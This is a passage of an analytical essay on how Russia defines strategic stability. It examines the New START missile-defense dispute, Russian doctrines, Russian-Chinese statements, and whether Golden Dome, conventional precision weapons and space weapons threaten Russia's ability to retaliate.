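Those who considered the ambiguity harmless could argue that the disputed words changed neither country's legal position. Russia would have had the right to withdraw even without its statement, and the United States could build any missile defenses it liked, except by converting silos, which it had not planned to do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Preamble and Missile Defense, Again* (2010) says the preamble merely records a link between offense and defense that is "an objective reality". Critics worried that, even without a legal limit, the Russian threat to leave might have a "chilling effect" on American programs. The record gives this little support. The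 Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* (2010) found that spending on missile defense grew steadily through the 1990s, when the ABM Treaty was still in force, and that Congress had given the programs nearly all the money that presidents requested.

Others thought the treaty had only put off the argument. In December 2010 the Carnegie Endowment described missile defense as a much harder problem than the reductions and said the two governments had yet to make the basic political decisions about it. A month earlier, at a summit in Lisbon, NATO and Russia had agreed to look for ways to cooperate on European missile defense, but they found none that both would accept. In November 2011 Medvedev failed to get a formal assurance about the system from Obama in Honolulu. He then threatened to fit Russian missiles with better means of penetrating defenses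 and to put tactical missiles near Poland, and said Russia might leave New START, as the Carnegie Endowment reported. American and NATO officials replied that they would go ahead with the system regardless, according to the Arms Control Association.

The dispute over missile defense returned within ten months of the treaty's entry into force, in the terms Russia had set out in April 2010. New START had plainly only postponed the disagreement over a common understanding of strategic stability. Still, the view that this did the treaty itself no harm holds up rather well. Russia never used the withdrawal clause, and New START stayed in force until February 2026, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

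Obama had told Medvedev that he would give up the treaty rather than accept a limit on defenses, and the Senate resolution suggests he had little choice. The two governments therefore probably could not have agreed on a clearer text on missile defense. Without the ambiguity, they would have had the same quarrel over interceptors in 2011, but with no inspections and no ceiling of 1,550 warheads. This ambiguity is easier to defend than that of June 1990 because each government had published its reading before the signing, so neither could claim that the other had misled it.

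## What does Russia now count as part of strategic stability?

In February 2010, two months before he signed New START, Medvedev approved a new military doctrine. It uses the term "strategic stability" without defining it, so readers have to infer the official Russian meaning. Collin McDowell's *Stability by Any Other Name* does this by comparing Russian and American documents from 2010 to 2020. It examines the sentences that contain the term and the dangers that each document lists. The lists need some care, because a military doctrine includes whatever might lead to a war, such as terrorism or separatism, whether or not anyone considers it part of strategic stability.

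### The military doctrines of 2010 and 2014

Russia's 2010 military doctrine lists maintaining strategic stability and "the nuclear deterrence potential at an adequate level" among the tasks for preventing war. *The New, 2010 Russian Military Doctrine*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that "adequate" means able to inflict a set amount of damage on an aggressor. This use is close to the narrow definition of strategic stability because it ties stability to a force that can retaliate.

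The term also appears in the list of external dangers, which includes attempts "to destabilize the situation in individual states and regions and to undermine strategic stability". McDowell thinks this probably refers to the "color revolutions", the popular uprisings in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. If so, Russia's definition of strategic stability includes changes of government in neighboring countries. However, the sentence joins the two phrases with "and", so it may name two separate dangers.

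A separate item on weapons covers strategic missile defenses, the militarization of outer space and strategic non-nuclear precision weapons. The drafters objected that missile defenses undermine "global stability" and violate "the established correlation of forces in the nuclear-missile sphere".

The second complaint is about parity, which the 1990 statement never mentioned. Suslov writes that Moscow treated any departure from rough numerical equality with the United States as a threat to strategic stability throughout the 1990s and 2000s. The original concept required only that each side be sure it could retaliate, and a much smaller force may be enough for that. Suslov gives the example of China, which has deterred the United States without being near parity. Parity is a Russian addition to the 1990 meaning. It is easy to overlook because it concerns only nuclear weapons.

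The Russian drafters also distinguished dangers, which could lead to a threat of war under certain conditions, from threats, which involve a real possibility of war. They classed missile defense as only a danger, but interference with nuclear forces, their command or the early warning system as a threat. Interference of this kind fits the narrow definition better than any other item, although the text does not connect it with any kind of stability.

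Russia adopted its next doctrine in December 2014, nine months after annexing Crimea (Russian Federation, 2014). By McDowell's count, the doctrine uses the term "strategic stability" only once. That passage, on cooperation with other states, calls for strengthening strategic stability "at global and regional levels" on the basis of international law. Elsewhere the drafters mostly replaced the term with "global and regional stability".

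| 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|
| Danger: destabilizing states and regions and undermining **strategic stability** | Danger: destabilizing states and regions and undermining **global and regional stability** |
| Task: maintain **strategic stability** and the nuclear deterrent | Task: maintain **global and regional stability** and the nuclear deterrent |
| Danger: missile defenses that undermine **global stability** | The same |
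| No equivalent | Danger: using information technology against states' sovereignty in ways that threaten **global and regional stability** |

McDowell concludes that the two terms are interchangeable. If he is right, everything the 2014 doctrine calls a threat to global or regional stability, including the hostile use of information technology, also threatens strategic stability in the Russian sense.

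The second row is his best evidence, because the drafters changed one phrase and left the rest of the task alone. But in the first row, they may have changed the wording simply because the old term did not fit. Unrest in a region obviously undermines regional stability, while its effect on strategic stability needs some explaining. They also gave the overthrow of neighboring governments a separate item, which does not mention stability. Neither explanation accounts for every change. The drafters were probably not treating "strategic stability" as a precise term, so the 2014 text is weak evidence for any exact Russian definition.

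The changes to the list of weapons are easier to interpret. The 2014 doctrine adds "the global strike concept", meaning American plans to hit distant targets quickly with conventional weapons. It narrows the complaint about space from militarization, which could cover any military satellite, to an intention to put weapons there. It also adds the task of resisting attempts to gain "military superiority" through missile defenses, weapons in space or precision weapons, which again concerns parity more than first strikes. The doctrine still leaves room for joint missile defenses with Russia as an equal partner, an idea that goes back to the Global Protection System of 1992.

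### "All factors, without exception"

Lavrov gave a longer list in 2011, between the two doctrines. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, quoted by McDowell, he said nuclear reductions were inseparable from progress on "all aspects of strengthening international security and strategic stability". He named four aspects: missile defense, strategic conventional arms, weapons in space, and "qualitative and quantitative imbalances of conventional arms".

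Lavrov's first three points match the 2010 doctrine. The fourth goes well beyond it, because it covers tanks, aircraft and troops as well as the few conventional weapons that can reach a missile silo. But Lavrov was speaking of international security and strategic stability together, so he may have been thinking of international security when he mentioned conventional forces.

Russian officials soon had a general phrase they could use instead of such lists. Under its foreign policy concept of November 2016, Russia accepts further nuclear reductions only if they take account of "all factors affecting global strategic stability, without exception". McDowell calls the phrase an "almost-traditional refrain", and a slightly different version appeared in a Russian statement on arms talks in April 2020.

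The formula sets a condition for negotiating but defines nothing. Because it names no factors, Moscow can add one without amending a document, and the other side cannot tell when it has met the condition. Moscow has also made at least one exception, despite the formula's words "without exception." Russia has a large arsenal of tactical nuclear weapons, which Washington has long wanted to discuss and which plainly affect the chance that somebody will use a nuclear weapon first. But according to Suslov, Moscow strongly opposes extending arms control to them because they make up for NATO's superiority in conventional forces.

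Russia still uses the formula. In an interview reported by TASS, the Russian state news agency, on August 21, 2026, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia was open to dialogue if its opponents were ready to consider "all factors affecting strategic stability". He also recalled that Putin wanted any renewed strategic dialogue to be part of a wider effort to normalize relations and remove "fundamental security-related contradictions". Ryabkov made political relations a condition for discussing strategic stability rather than part of its definition, but the two governments would have to settle much the same issues either way.

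### Information and foreign policy

Russia's information security doctrine of December 2016 discusses at some length how technology affects strategic stability. Part of that discussion fits easily within the narrow definition. Kommersant's *Архитектура неопределенности* describes a duty officer who sees a satellite channel fail at night. The channel carries both missile warnings and encrypted messages between headquarters. The cause could be a software fault, hackers, a foreign intelligence operation or preparation for a missile strike, and he has minutes to decide which. A country in that position has a reason to launch early, just as it would if it feared an attack on its silos.

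The doctrine also covers the flow of information across borders for geopolitical ends, which is a separate subject because a foreign broadcast cannot disable a missile. The two subjects appear together because Russian doctrine does not treat cyberspace as a separate theater of war. Kommersant explains that it regards operations there as part of a broader task of countering information threats. Reading the information doctrine together with the 2014 military doctrine, McDowell infers that Russia counts the protection of its "information sovereignty" as part of strategic stability. His conclusion depends on his view that the terms in the military doctrine are interchangeable.

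He finds Russia's 2016 foreign policy concept mostly conventional. It describes new weapons, missile defenses and weapons in space as threats to strategic stability, and calls for new arms control agreements. But it also links strategic stability to relations among nuclear-armed states, a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, controls on dual-use exports and the prevention of nuclear terrorism. These have little to do with whether Russia or the United States could survive a first strike, though they resemble the last two clauses of the 1990 statement, on terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons.

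Strategic stability regained some prominence in the National Security Strategy that Putin approved in July 2021. According to VPK.name's *Стратегическое сдерживание в политике нацбезопасности РФ*, the strategy makes it both a national interest and a strategic priority.

Russia's foreign policy concept of March 2023 followed a sharp deterioration in relations with the West, as the preface to the Diplomatic Academy's *Геополитический перелом и Россия* (2023) notes. Its treatment of strategic stability is surprisingly traditional, given that it was issued in the second year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. It names strategic parity and peaceful coexistence with the United States as Russian interests and refers to the two countries' special responsibility for strategic stability. It also keeps the condition that further nuclear reductions must take all relevant factors into account. It makes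 many complaints about American policy but adds little to the list of these factors.

### The nuclear deterrence principles

The *Basic Principles* on nuclear deterrence, which Putin approved in June 2020, mention neither strategic stability nor global and regional stability. They are therefore indirect evidence about the definition, but they do show which developments Moscow connects with its own use of nuclear weapons. McDowell lists the main ones:

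- missile defenses, and missile defense or strike systems in space;
- non-nuclear precision weapons and hypersonic weapons;
- nuclear weapons on the territory of countries that do not own any, which is how NATO bases American bombs in Europe.

Russia's conditions for nuclear use include two that its military doctrines had not mentioned: it might use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way to its territory, or if an enemy attacked sites it needs for nuclear retaliation. Both concern the survival of its second-strike capability. McDowell thinks the first could help crisis stability by removing doubt about whether Russia would launch on warning. He worries about the second because many Russian systems can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so an enemy in a conventional war might bomb what it took for a conventional base and meet the condition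 by mistake.

The principles also aim nuclear deterrence at countries and alliances that regard Russia as a potential adversary and have large conventional forces. Russian thinking about nuclear weapons therefore takes account of conventional strength itself, as Lavrov did in his speech.

Russia's revised nuclear deterrence policy of November 2024 added to its list of dangers the creation or enlargement of military alliances, large exercises near Russia's borders and attempts to cut off part of its territory. In 2010 Russia had treated the approach of NATO's infrastructure as a danger for its armed forces in general to deal with, but by 2024 it included alliance enlargement among the developments that nuclear deterrence was supposed to counter. The revision also lowered the stated threshold for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, from a threat to the existence of the state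 to a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Under the narrow definition of strategic stability, Russia's own policy now weakens stability because it widens the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons first.

### The statements with China

Russia made its plainest official case for a broad definition jointly with China. In a June 2016 declaration on "global strategic stability", Putin and President Xi Jinping objected to the common view of strategic stability as a "purely military concept" about nuclear weapons. They thought this view failed to reflect how varied strategic issues had become.

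The declaration is mainly about states and alliances that seek a decisive military or technological advantage to impose their will. It also gives strategic stability a political side: respect for international law on the use of force and coercive measures, respect for other states' legitimate interests, and non-interference in their affairs. McDowell relates these principles to American sanctions, the annexation of Crimea, China's expansion in the South China Sea, and Western criticism of both countries on human rights. He points out that if Moscow includes all this when it asks Washington to consider every factor, the United States would have to reverse several major policies before the two could agree that their relationship was stable.

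In the declaration, Russia officially and explicitly endorsed strategic stability in Warner's third sense, as harmonious relations among states.

The later statements shifted toward specific treaties and weapons. In June 2019 Putin and Xi gave more space to particular treaties, including the one on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States was then leaving, and New START, which needed an extension. Their statement of May 2025 criticized the Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a national missile defense partly based in space. They objected that the plan abandoned the inseparable link between strategic offensive and defensive arms. Gromyko had brought that argument to Geneva forty years earlier, and China had since joined Russia in making it. The two leaders also objected to the expansion of alliances and military bases close to the borders of other nuclear powers, so their idea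 of strategic stability still had a political side.

The joint statements also change which countries the term covers. In 1990 it described a relationship between two countries, while "global" strategic stability has no fixed number of members. But Suslov wrote in 2020 that Russia opposed the Trump administration's wish to include China in the nuclear talks, partly because Russia would have lost its position as Washington's only partner on strategic stability.

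### Where the factors fall on Warner's scale

| Factor | Where it appears | Closest of Warner's senses |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense | Both military doctrines; Lavrov in 2011; the foreign policy concept of 2016 | First: it could stop a weakened retaliation |
| Conventional precision strike | Both military doctrines; Lavrov in 2011 | First: it could destroy silos and command posts |
| Weapons in space | Both military doctrines; Lavrov in 2011; the foreign policy concept of 2016 | First: they could intercept missiles or blind early warning |
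| Imbalances in conventional forces | Lavrov in 2011 | Second: they make a war between nuclear powers more tempting |
| Upheaval in neighboring states | The military doctrine of 2010, as McDowell reads it | Third |
| Information flows across borders | The information security doctrine of 2016, as McDowell reads it | Third |
| Interference and unlawful coercion | The Russian–Chinese declaration of 2016 | Third |

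The first three factors fit the narrow definition only to the extent that the weapons could actually weaken Russia's ability to retaliate. These factors also recur most often and are stated most clearly, while two of the last four depend on how ambiguous sentences are read. Russia does use a broad definition, but its military core is much better documented than its political additions.

Conventional imbalances are the hardest to classify. They could also fit the narrow definition, which covers first use of nuclear weapons by a country that is losing a conventional war. Russia's 2010 doctrine reserves the right to such use if the existence of the state is at risk. But Lavrov asked for the imbalances themselves to be eliminated, which is a request about the general balance of power.

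### How Russian specialists see it

Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at IMEMO, a state research institute in Moscow, reviewed the meanings of strategic stability in *Стабильная стратегичность*, published in the Russian edition of Russia in Global Affairs in September 2026. He emphasizes that the number of factors affecting strategic stability is steadily growing, but he finds the narrow definitions, such as an absence of incentives for a nuclear first strike, the most elegant. As an example of a broad definition, he cites Russia's Defense Ministry, whose leaders sometimes include international terrorism and confrontation in the information space.

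He also compares two phrases that China has used. He thinks "global strategic stability", the phrase in the Russian–Chinese statements, covers fairly traditional subjects such as arms control and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This describes the 2019 statement better than the 2016 one. "Constructive strategic stability", which Beijing has proposed as a basis for its relations with Washington, is wider and concerns the peaceful coexistence of two superpowers in general.

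Adding factors, such as a computer attack on early warning, does not change the condition that Bush and Gorbachev cared about. But Stefanovich himself has used a wider condition. The abstract of *30+ лет стратегической стабильности* (Stefanovich, 2021) describes relations in which a large-scale armed conflict between great powers is as unlikely as possible.

Others in Moscow are now changing the condition deliberately. In 2019 Sergei Karaganov and Suslov proposed a "new understanding" of multilateral strategic stability in *Новое понимание и пути укрепления многосторонней стратегической стабильности*. The report followed a discussion at the Foreign Ministry and had the ministry's support. Trenin, who now heads the Russian International Affairs Council, goes further. In *Стратегическая головоломка*, which appeared as New START expired in February 2026, he writes that strategic stability now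 means that major powers, above all nuclear ones, have no incentive to fight each other, and no longer means rough parity and arms treaties. This definition is close to Warner's second sense, and it drops the parity that Moscow had defended for two decades.

Trenin's main evidence is the war in Ukraine. In spring 2022, he argues, the United States was openly seeking Russia's strategic defeat while New START was in force and Washington was offering talks on strategic stability. By the narrow definition, the relationship might still have looked fairly stable. A book he edited, with contributions from Karaganov and Stefanovich, warns that a nuclear war could begin with strategic stability technically intact until the last minute, as quoted in Kommersant's *Российские эксперты представили книгу о стабильности в многополярном мире*. The book considers a massive surprise attack much less likely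 than before and concludes that stability now requires ruling out any war between nuclear powers.

The example shows that a treaty can coexist with a dangerous conflict, but not that the treaty's limits were useless. Trenin accepts that verified limits make arsenals more predictable, but doubts that the American–Russian agreements could be extended to nine nuclear-armed countries. He recommends dialogue, exchanges of information and keeping communication channels open. Stefanovich thinks governments need more than knowledge of one another's real red lines, and calls for legally binding limits on what they may do and with which weapons.

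## How strong is Russia's case for the wider definition?

Russia's military additions to the definition of strategic stability are easier to test than its political ones. Analysts can use the number and performance of missile defenses, conventional precision weapons and weapons in space to estimate whether they could weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, but nobody can calculate how much foreign interference makes a relationship unstable.

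### The combined threat

The argument has four steps:

1. American nuclear weapons strike Russian silos, bases and command posts.
2. Conventional precision weapons join the attack. They destroy softer targets, such as radars and parked bombers, which leaves more nuclear warheads for the hard ones.
3. Russia retaliates with whatever is left, through a damaged command system.
4. American defenses, which could have done little against the whole Russian force, now face only the remainder.

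Arbatov (2019) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* that most of this reasoning also lay behind the 1990 statement. He writes that the two governments assumed an attacker would try to destroy the other side's forces at their bases, then use defenses to limit the damage from retaliation by the surviving forces. If he is right, Russia has added the second step and kept the rest.

Some arithmetic shows why the steps should be considered together. Suppose Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads, the former New START limit, and American interceptors never miss. Suppose also that the United States either has 44 interceptors and fires four at each warhead, or has 400 and fires two at each.

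| Russian warheads left | 44 interceptors, four per warhead | 400 interceptors, two per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 (no first strike) | 11 stopped, 1,539 get through | 200 stopped, 1,350 get through |
| 300 | 11 stopped, 289 get through | 200 stopped, 100 get through |
| 50 | 11 stopped, 39 get through | All 50 stopped |

If 300 Russian warheads survive and the United States has 44 interceptors, the defense hardly matters. If 50 survive and the United States has 400 interceptors, it could in theory stop the whole retaliation and have 300 interceptors left. It would need both the first strike and the larger defense to do this, because 50 warheads would get through without the defense and 1,350 without the first strike.

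The result depends most on how many warheads survive. The first strike must destroy about 81 percent of the Russian force to leave 300 warheads, and about 97 percent to leave 50. A Borei-class submarine can carry 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, so one fully loaded boat that escaped at sea could hold more than 50 warheads.

The other big assumption is that interceptors never miss. If each one has an even chance of hitting, two shots stop a warhead 75 percent of the time, and about 12 of the 50 get through. If the defender fired all 400, eight at each warhead, it would stop all 50 about four times in five. But these figures hold only if misses are independent, and if the interceptors share a fault, eight shots may work no better than one.

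Decoys are the obvious way to cause such a shared failure. Suppose nine decoys accompany each of the 50 warheads and the defender cannot tell decoys from warheads. The defender would then face 500 objects, and 400 interceptors fired in pairs could engage 200 of them. On average, 20 of those would be warheads, so the other 30 warheads would get through even if no interceptor missed.

### What American defenses can do now

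As in the example, the United States has 44 interceptors to defend it against intercontinental missiles, based in silos in Alaska and California. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026), even a moderate attack would overwhelm them. They have hit their targets in slightly more than half of intercept tests since 1999, and the testers largely chose the conditions.

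A test in November 2020 gives Moscow a better argument. An SM-3 IIA interceptor, fired from an American destroyer, hit a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile. The Pentagon had cancelled the more ambitious SM-3 IIB in 2013, but the test showed that the IIA, designed for shorter-range threats, also had some ability against long-range missiles. The 1997 agreements on theater defenses had tried to deal with this overlap between theater and strategic defenses. Because the SM-3 is carried on ships, the United States could eventually have hundreds of these interceptors and move them around, so the figure of 400 is not absurd. Still, one hit on one target is little evidence of how the interceptors would perform against a real attack with many warheads and decoys, and the ships would have to be in the right place when it came.

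Vladimir Dvorkin, the retired Russian general who had thought New START balanced, is skeptical of his government's complaints. He writes in *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation* (2019) that the effect of missile defense on Russia's second-strike capability "should not be overstated" for the foreseeable future. He argues that a dense defense might stop one or several missiles carrying simple countermeasures but could not protect a country from hundreds of warheads. Russian missiles also carry devices that he expects to defeat the kind of defense the United States was planning.

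This answers the case with 300 survivors better than the case with 50. For the case with 50, Dvorkin relies on a separate judgment that most of Russia's mobile land-based missiles would survive any initial American strike. Arbatov cites models of a nuclear exchange that support this judgment. In those models, under realistic conditions, neither side could destroy more than half of the other's forces, and the attacker would use up 20 percent more weapons than it hit.

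If half of 1,550 warheads survived, Russia would have 775. Four hundred perfect interceptors fired in pairs would stop 200 of them, and 575 would get through. (The models come from a chapter by Dvorkin published in 2017, so he and Arbatov are not two independent witnesses. They also describe forces under the New START limits, which no longer apply.)

Arbatov adds that the balance had improved by the standards of 1990. Submarine and mobile land-based missiles, which are the hardest to destroy, had grown from 30–40 percent to 60–70 percent of the two strategic arsenals. The average number of warheads on each missile or bomber had fallen from five to two.

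Putin's own statements also weaken the Russian case. Dvorkin reports that in 2015 Putin told officers that forty new intercontinental missiles would be able to overcome "the most technically advanced anti-missile defense systems". He was just as confident in December 2001. If he is right, American defenses do not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.

Russia can reply that its missiles get through because it keeps paying to improve them. That seems a fair point, but it concerns arms-race stability more than crisis stability. A defense that would fail in a war can still cause a buildup beforehand if the other side has to plan for what the defense may become in twenty years. The narrow definition covers arms-race stability, so Russia can make this argument without proving that American interceptors would work. But it has to show that fear of them, rather than habit or prestige, is driving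 its programs, which is much harder to demonstrate from outside.

### Conventional weapons against nuclear forces

Putin has also argued that accurate long-range conventional weapons make a disarming first strike possible. Dvorkin disputes this, citing three Russian military experts who calculated that the United States could not deliver simultaneous cruise missile strikes against even one of the Strategic Rocket Forces' positions in European Russia. Silos and underground command posts are so hardened that destroying one without nuclear weapons would take many accurate missiles, and even more if Russia interfered with their guidance.

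The United States would have to do this to several hundred targets across Russia at the same time. Assembling the forces would take a long time and be hard to hide, so Moscow could put its nuclear forces on high alert before the attack began. Dvorkin thinks hypersonic weapons would not change this much, since they are expensive and Washington will probably buy few of them.

Arbatov is less sure, and considers it "highly uncertain" whether conventional weapons will become accurate enough to destroy silos, or able to destroy mobile missiles. In 2019, non-nuclear cruise missiles had ranges below 2,000 kilometers and took about two hours to arrive, but both countries were developing weapons that could reach another continent within an hour. He has no doubt that existing cruise missiles can already hit softer targets, including radars, the light shelters of mobile missiles, submarines in port,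 bombers at their bases, forward warhead depots and the stations that control satellites.

Dvorkin asks whether Washington could deliberately disarm Russia without nuclear weapons, and his answer is convincing. Arbatov is worried about a different danger, a regional war between Russia and NATO in which either side might hit the other's radars and submarines during conventional fighting. Many of the missiles involved can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so the side under attack would not know which kind was coming until it exploded. Commanders who lost them this way might reasonably fear that a first strike had begun.

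That gives a frightened government an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, which is a good reason to include conventional precision strike in strategic stability, even under the narrow definition. But Putin gave a different reason, and this argument also applies to Russian missiles aimed at NATO.

The threat to Russia's mobile missiles is the part of the problem most likely to get worse. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review called for ways to "locate, track, and target mobile systems of regional adversaries". Arbatov writes that Russia sees itself as a target of these plans too. Its mobile missiles are much of what would survive an attack. If the United States could reliably find them, Dvorkin's reassurance about missile defense would lose much of its basis.

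### Golden Dome

For years American officials had told Moscow that their missile defenses were meant to stop attacks from Iran and North Korea. President Trump's executive order of January 27, 2025 made that explanation much harder to maintain. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the order called for a defense against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", and Russia is plainly among the peers. Trump soon changed the project's name from the Iron Dome for America to the Golden Dome.

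The order also required large numbers of space-based interceptors. These would attack a missile in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes, while its engines are burning. One hit at that stage destroys every warhead and decoy on board. But an interceptor has to be very close when the missile rises, so it must orbit at only 300 to 500 kilometers. At any moment most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth, and atmospheric drag brings each one down after about five years.

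SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 analysis by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress. Engaging just ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 interceptor satellites, or 780 for each missile. At $22 million each, with nearly 1,600 replacements a year, the satellites would cost about $720 billion over 20 years. The rest of the system brings the total to $1.2 trillion.

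Ten missiles are a tiny part of an undamaged Russian force, but they could be most of what remains after a first strike. If the 50 surviving warheads in the earlier example sat on ten missiles, five on each, and Russia launched them together, the CBO's constellation could engage them all. Engaging a missile does not guarantee destroying it, and Russia could also spread its launches out or use submarines and bombers. The independent estimate that makes Golden Dome look weak against a full attack is therefore consistent with Russia's worry about an attack by its weakened force. However, the first strike would still have to destroy 97 percent of the Russian force without any help from the satellites.

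The CBO said its notional system could not "fully counter a large attack of the sort that Russia or China might" launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The CBO called the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on how capable an adversary believes the defense to be and how it responds.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how close the CBO's design is to the real one. The CBO called its design "one illustrative approach" (PBS News, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026), and the Pentagon has refused its requests for briefings. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says the CBO "is not estimating what I'm building" and estimates that the program will cost $185 billion over ten years. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the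 CBO's estimate depends on assumptions about the number and types of interceptors, and he credited the office for admitting that it does not know the final cost. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, and space-based interceptors account for most of the difference.

On September 17, 2026, Guetlein described a much smaller project than the executive order suggests. He said the priority is defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation means a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The Pentagon would connect existing systems for this purpose by 2028 and add new technologies, such as directed energy, by 2035.

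By Schelling's reasoning, protecting leaders against a surprise attack can be stabilizing because it makes retaliation more certain. A few interceptors around Washington would protect American leaders without endangering Russia's deterrent. A constellation of interceptors in orbit that passes over Russian missile fields might protect them too, but Russia would also worry that it could stop a Russian retaliatory strike.

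The constellation may never be built. Twelve contractors have passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* quotes Guetlein telling lawmakers, "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production." The Arms Control Association reports that Trump asked Congress for $18 billion for Golden Dome in 2027 through a special budget bill, but that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that this was unlikely to happen. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that Guetlein had warned a month earlier that, without the additional funding, the effort would probably end.

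Russia's complaint now extends beyond defense. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, its representative at the Conference on Disarmament, said Golden Dome "also includes offensive strike capabilities" because it is meant to counter missile attacks before launch, TASS reported. The executive order does mention this aim, and a weapon that destroys missiles before launch is counterforce, even in a missile defense program. But neither of Guetlein's two stages, as he described them in September, includes such a weapon, so Gatilov was describing an aim in a presidential order, not something the Pentagon is known to be building.

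Golden Dome thus makes Russia's case stronger about the future than about the present. New missiles and submarines take many years to develop and then serve for decades, so a Russian planner cannot wait until 2035 to see what the Americans have built. But as of October 2026, Golden Dome has no interceptors in space, and its budget for next year is in doubt.

### Weapons in orbit

The United States does have weapons of some kind in space. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced them at a conference near Washington on September 14, 2026. *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability*, from the Russian news agency Sputnik, paraphrases him as saying that the country had "a sufficient number of orbital weapons" to protect its troops.

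That is not quite what Meink said. The U.S. Space Force headlined its official account *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026). In his speech, he described them as "capable of defending the joint force against hostile adversary action", according to an American magazine quoted in Global Times' *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’* (2026). He did not say how many there were. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, notes that he also declined to say what type they were and did not reveal when they were launched.

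"Space control" normally means protecting one's own satellites and interfering with an enemy's. A Space Force spokesperson said that the weapons could be used for offense as well as defense, according to Kiến Thức's *Mỹ lần đầu thừa nhận triển khai vũ khí trên quỹ đạo* (2026), a Vietnamese report. An unnamed Air Force official added that they might be able to disable a satellite helping an enemy attack American forces. Neither statement suggests that the weapons can shoot down missiles or hit targets on the ground.

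Whether space weapons affect Russia's ability to retaliate depends on which satellites they can reach. Dvorkin thought they had a limited impact on strategic stability in the 1990 sense, because a defense based in space could not stop a full retaliatory strike. Arbatov worries that weapons in space could disable early warning satellites or set off false alarms. Dvorkin's reasoning does not cover that concern, and Meink's silence leaves it unresolved.

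Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov responded two days after the speech. He said that Russia had received no notification but that the weapons were "not news to us". China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to "uphold global strategic stability", a phrase Beijing and Moscow had used together since 2016.

### Russia's own weapons

Russia's military argument would be more persuasive if Moscow applied it to itself. Arbatov is one of the few participants in the dispute to judge both countries by the 1990 statement. He finds three principles in it: an agreed relationship between offense and defense, fewer warheads on each missile, and a preference for weapons that can survive an attack. He concludes that American missile defense conflicts with the first and that Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, conflicts with the other two.

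The Sarmat is meant to replace the SS-18, which Washington had tried hard to eliminate in 1990. It sits in a silo and can carry many warheads. Forty Sarmats with ten warheads each would carry 400 warheads, about a quarter of the New START limit, and an attacker could destroy them with 80. It would be odd for Moscow to concentrate so many warheads in this way if it feared that too few would survive a first strike.

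Russia usually replies that the United States left it little choice. In March 2018, Putin presented the Sarmat and several other new weapons as an answer to American missile defenses and the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. A heavy missile like the Sarmat can carry many warheads and decoys, so it is a sensible way to get past interceptors, but only if it survives long enough to be launched. Arbatov thinks Russia's stated requirement to inflict an assigned level of damage on an aggressor probably means firing the heavy missiles on warning, before American warheads arrive. A satellite fault or a misread radar could then start a nuclear war. Dvorkin considers launching on warning dangerous, and also unnecessary because the surviving mobile missiles would be enough to retaliate.

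The other weapons from the 2018 speech have different effects:

- **Burevestnik**, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and **Poseidon**, a long-range nuclear torpedo, both avoid defenses against ballistic missiles. They are too slow to be much use in a surprise attack on American missiles, so they fit Russia's claim that it wants to secure its retaliation. They could still encourage an arms race.
- **Avangard** is a glider that a missile carries most of the way into space. It then maneuvers at very high speed. Arbatov warns that ground radars cannot work out in time where hypersonic weapons are going, so a government that plans to launch on warning would have to trust its satellites alone, and they periodically give false alarms.

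Russia has also built up the kind of conventional weapons it complains about. Putin said in 2018 that Russia's arsenal of precision cruise missiles had grown more than thirtyfold, and the country's 2014 military doctrine gives such weapons a role in strategic deterrence. They can reach radars, ports and air bases in NATO countries, just as American missiles can reach similar targets in Russia.

In space, too, both sides have such weapons. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, says that Russia and China are fielding jammers, directed-energy weapons and anti-satellite weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that he told a conference in August that American forces also need to be able to make destructive attacks on an adversary's space systems.

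Moscow answers that it has offered to negotiate. Ryabkov said in September that there was still time to create the conditions for preventing an arms race in space. Russia and China had proposed an agreement on space weapons at the United Nations years before, but it won little support. Dvorkin points out that a ban on placing weapons in space would not be enough, because weapons based on land, at sea or in the air can also attack satellites, and Russia has itself tested such a weapon.

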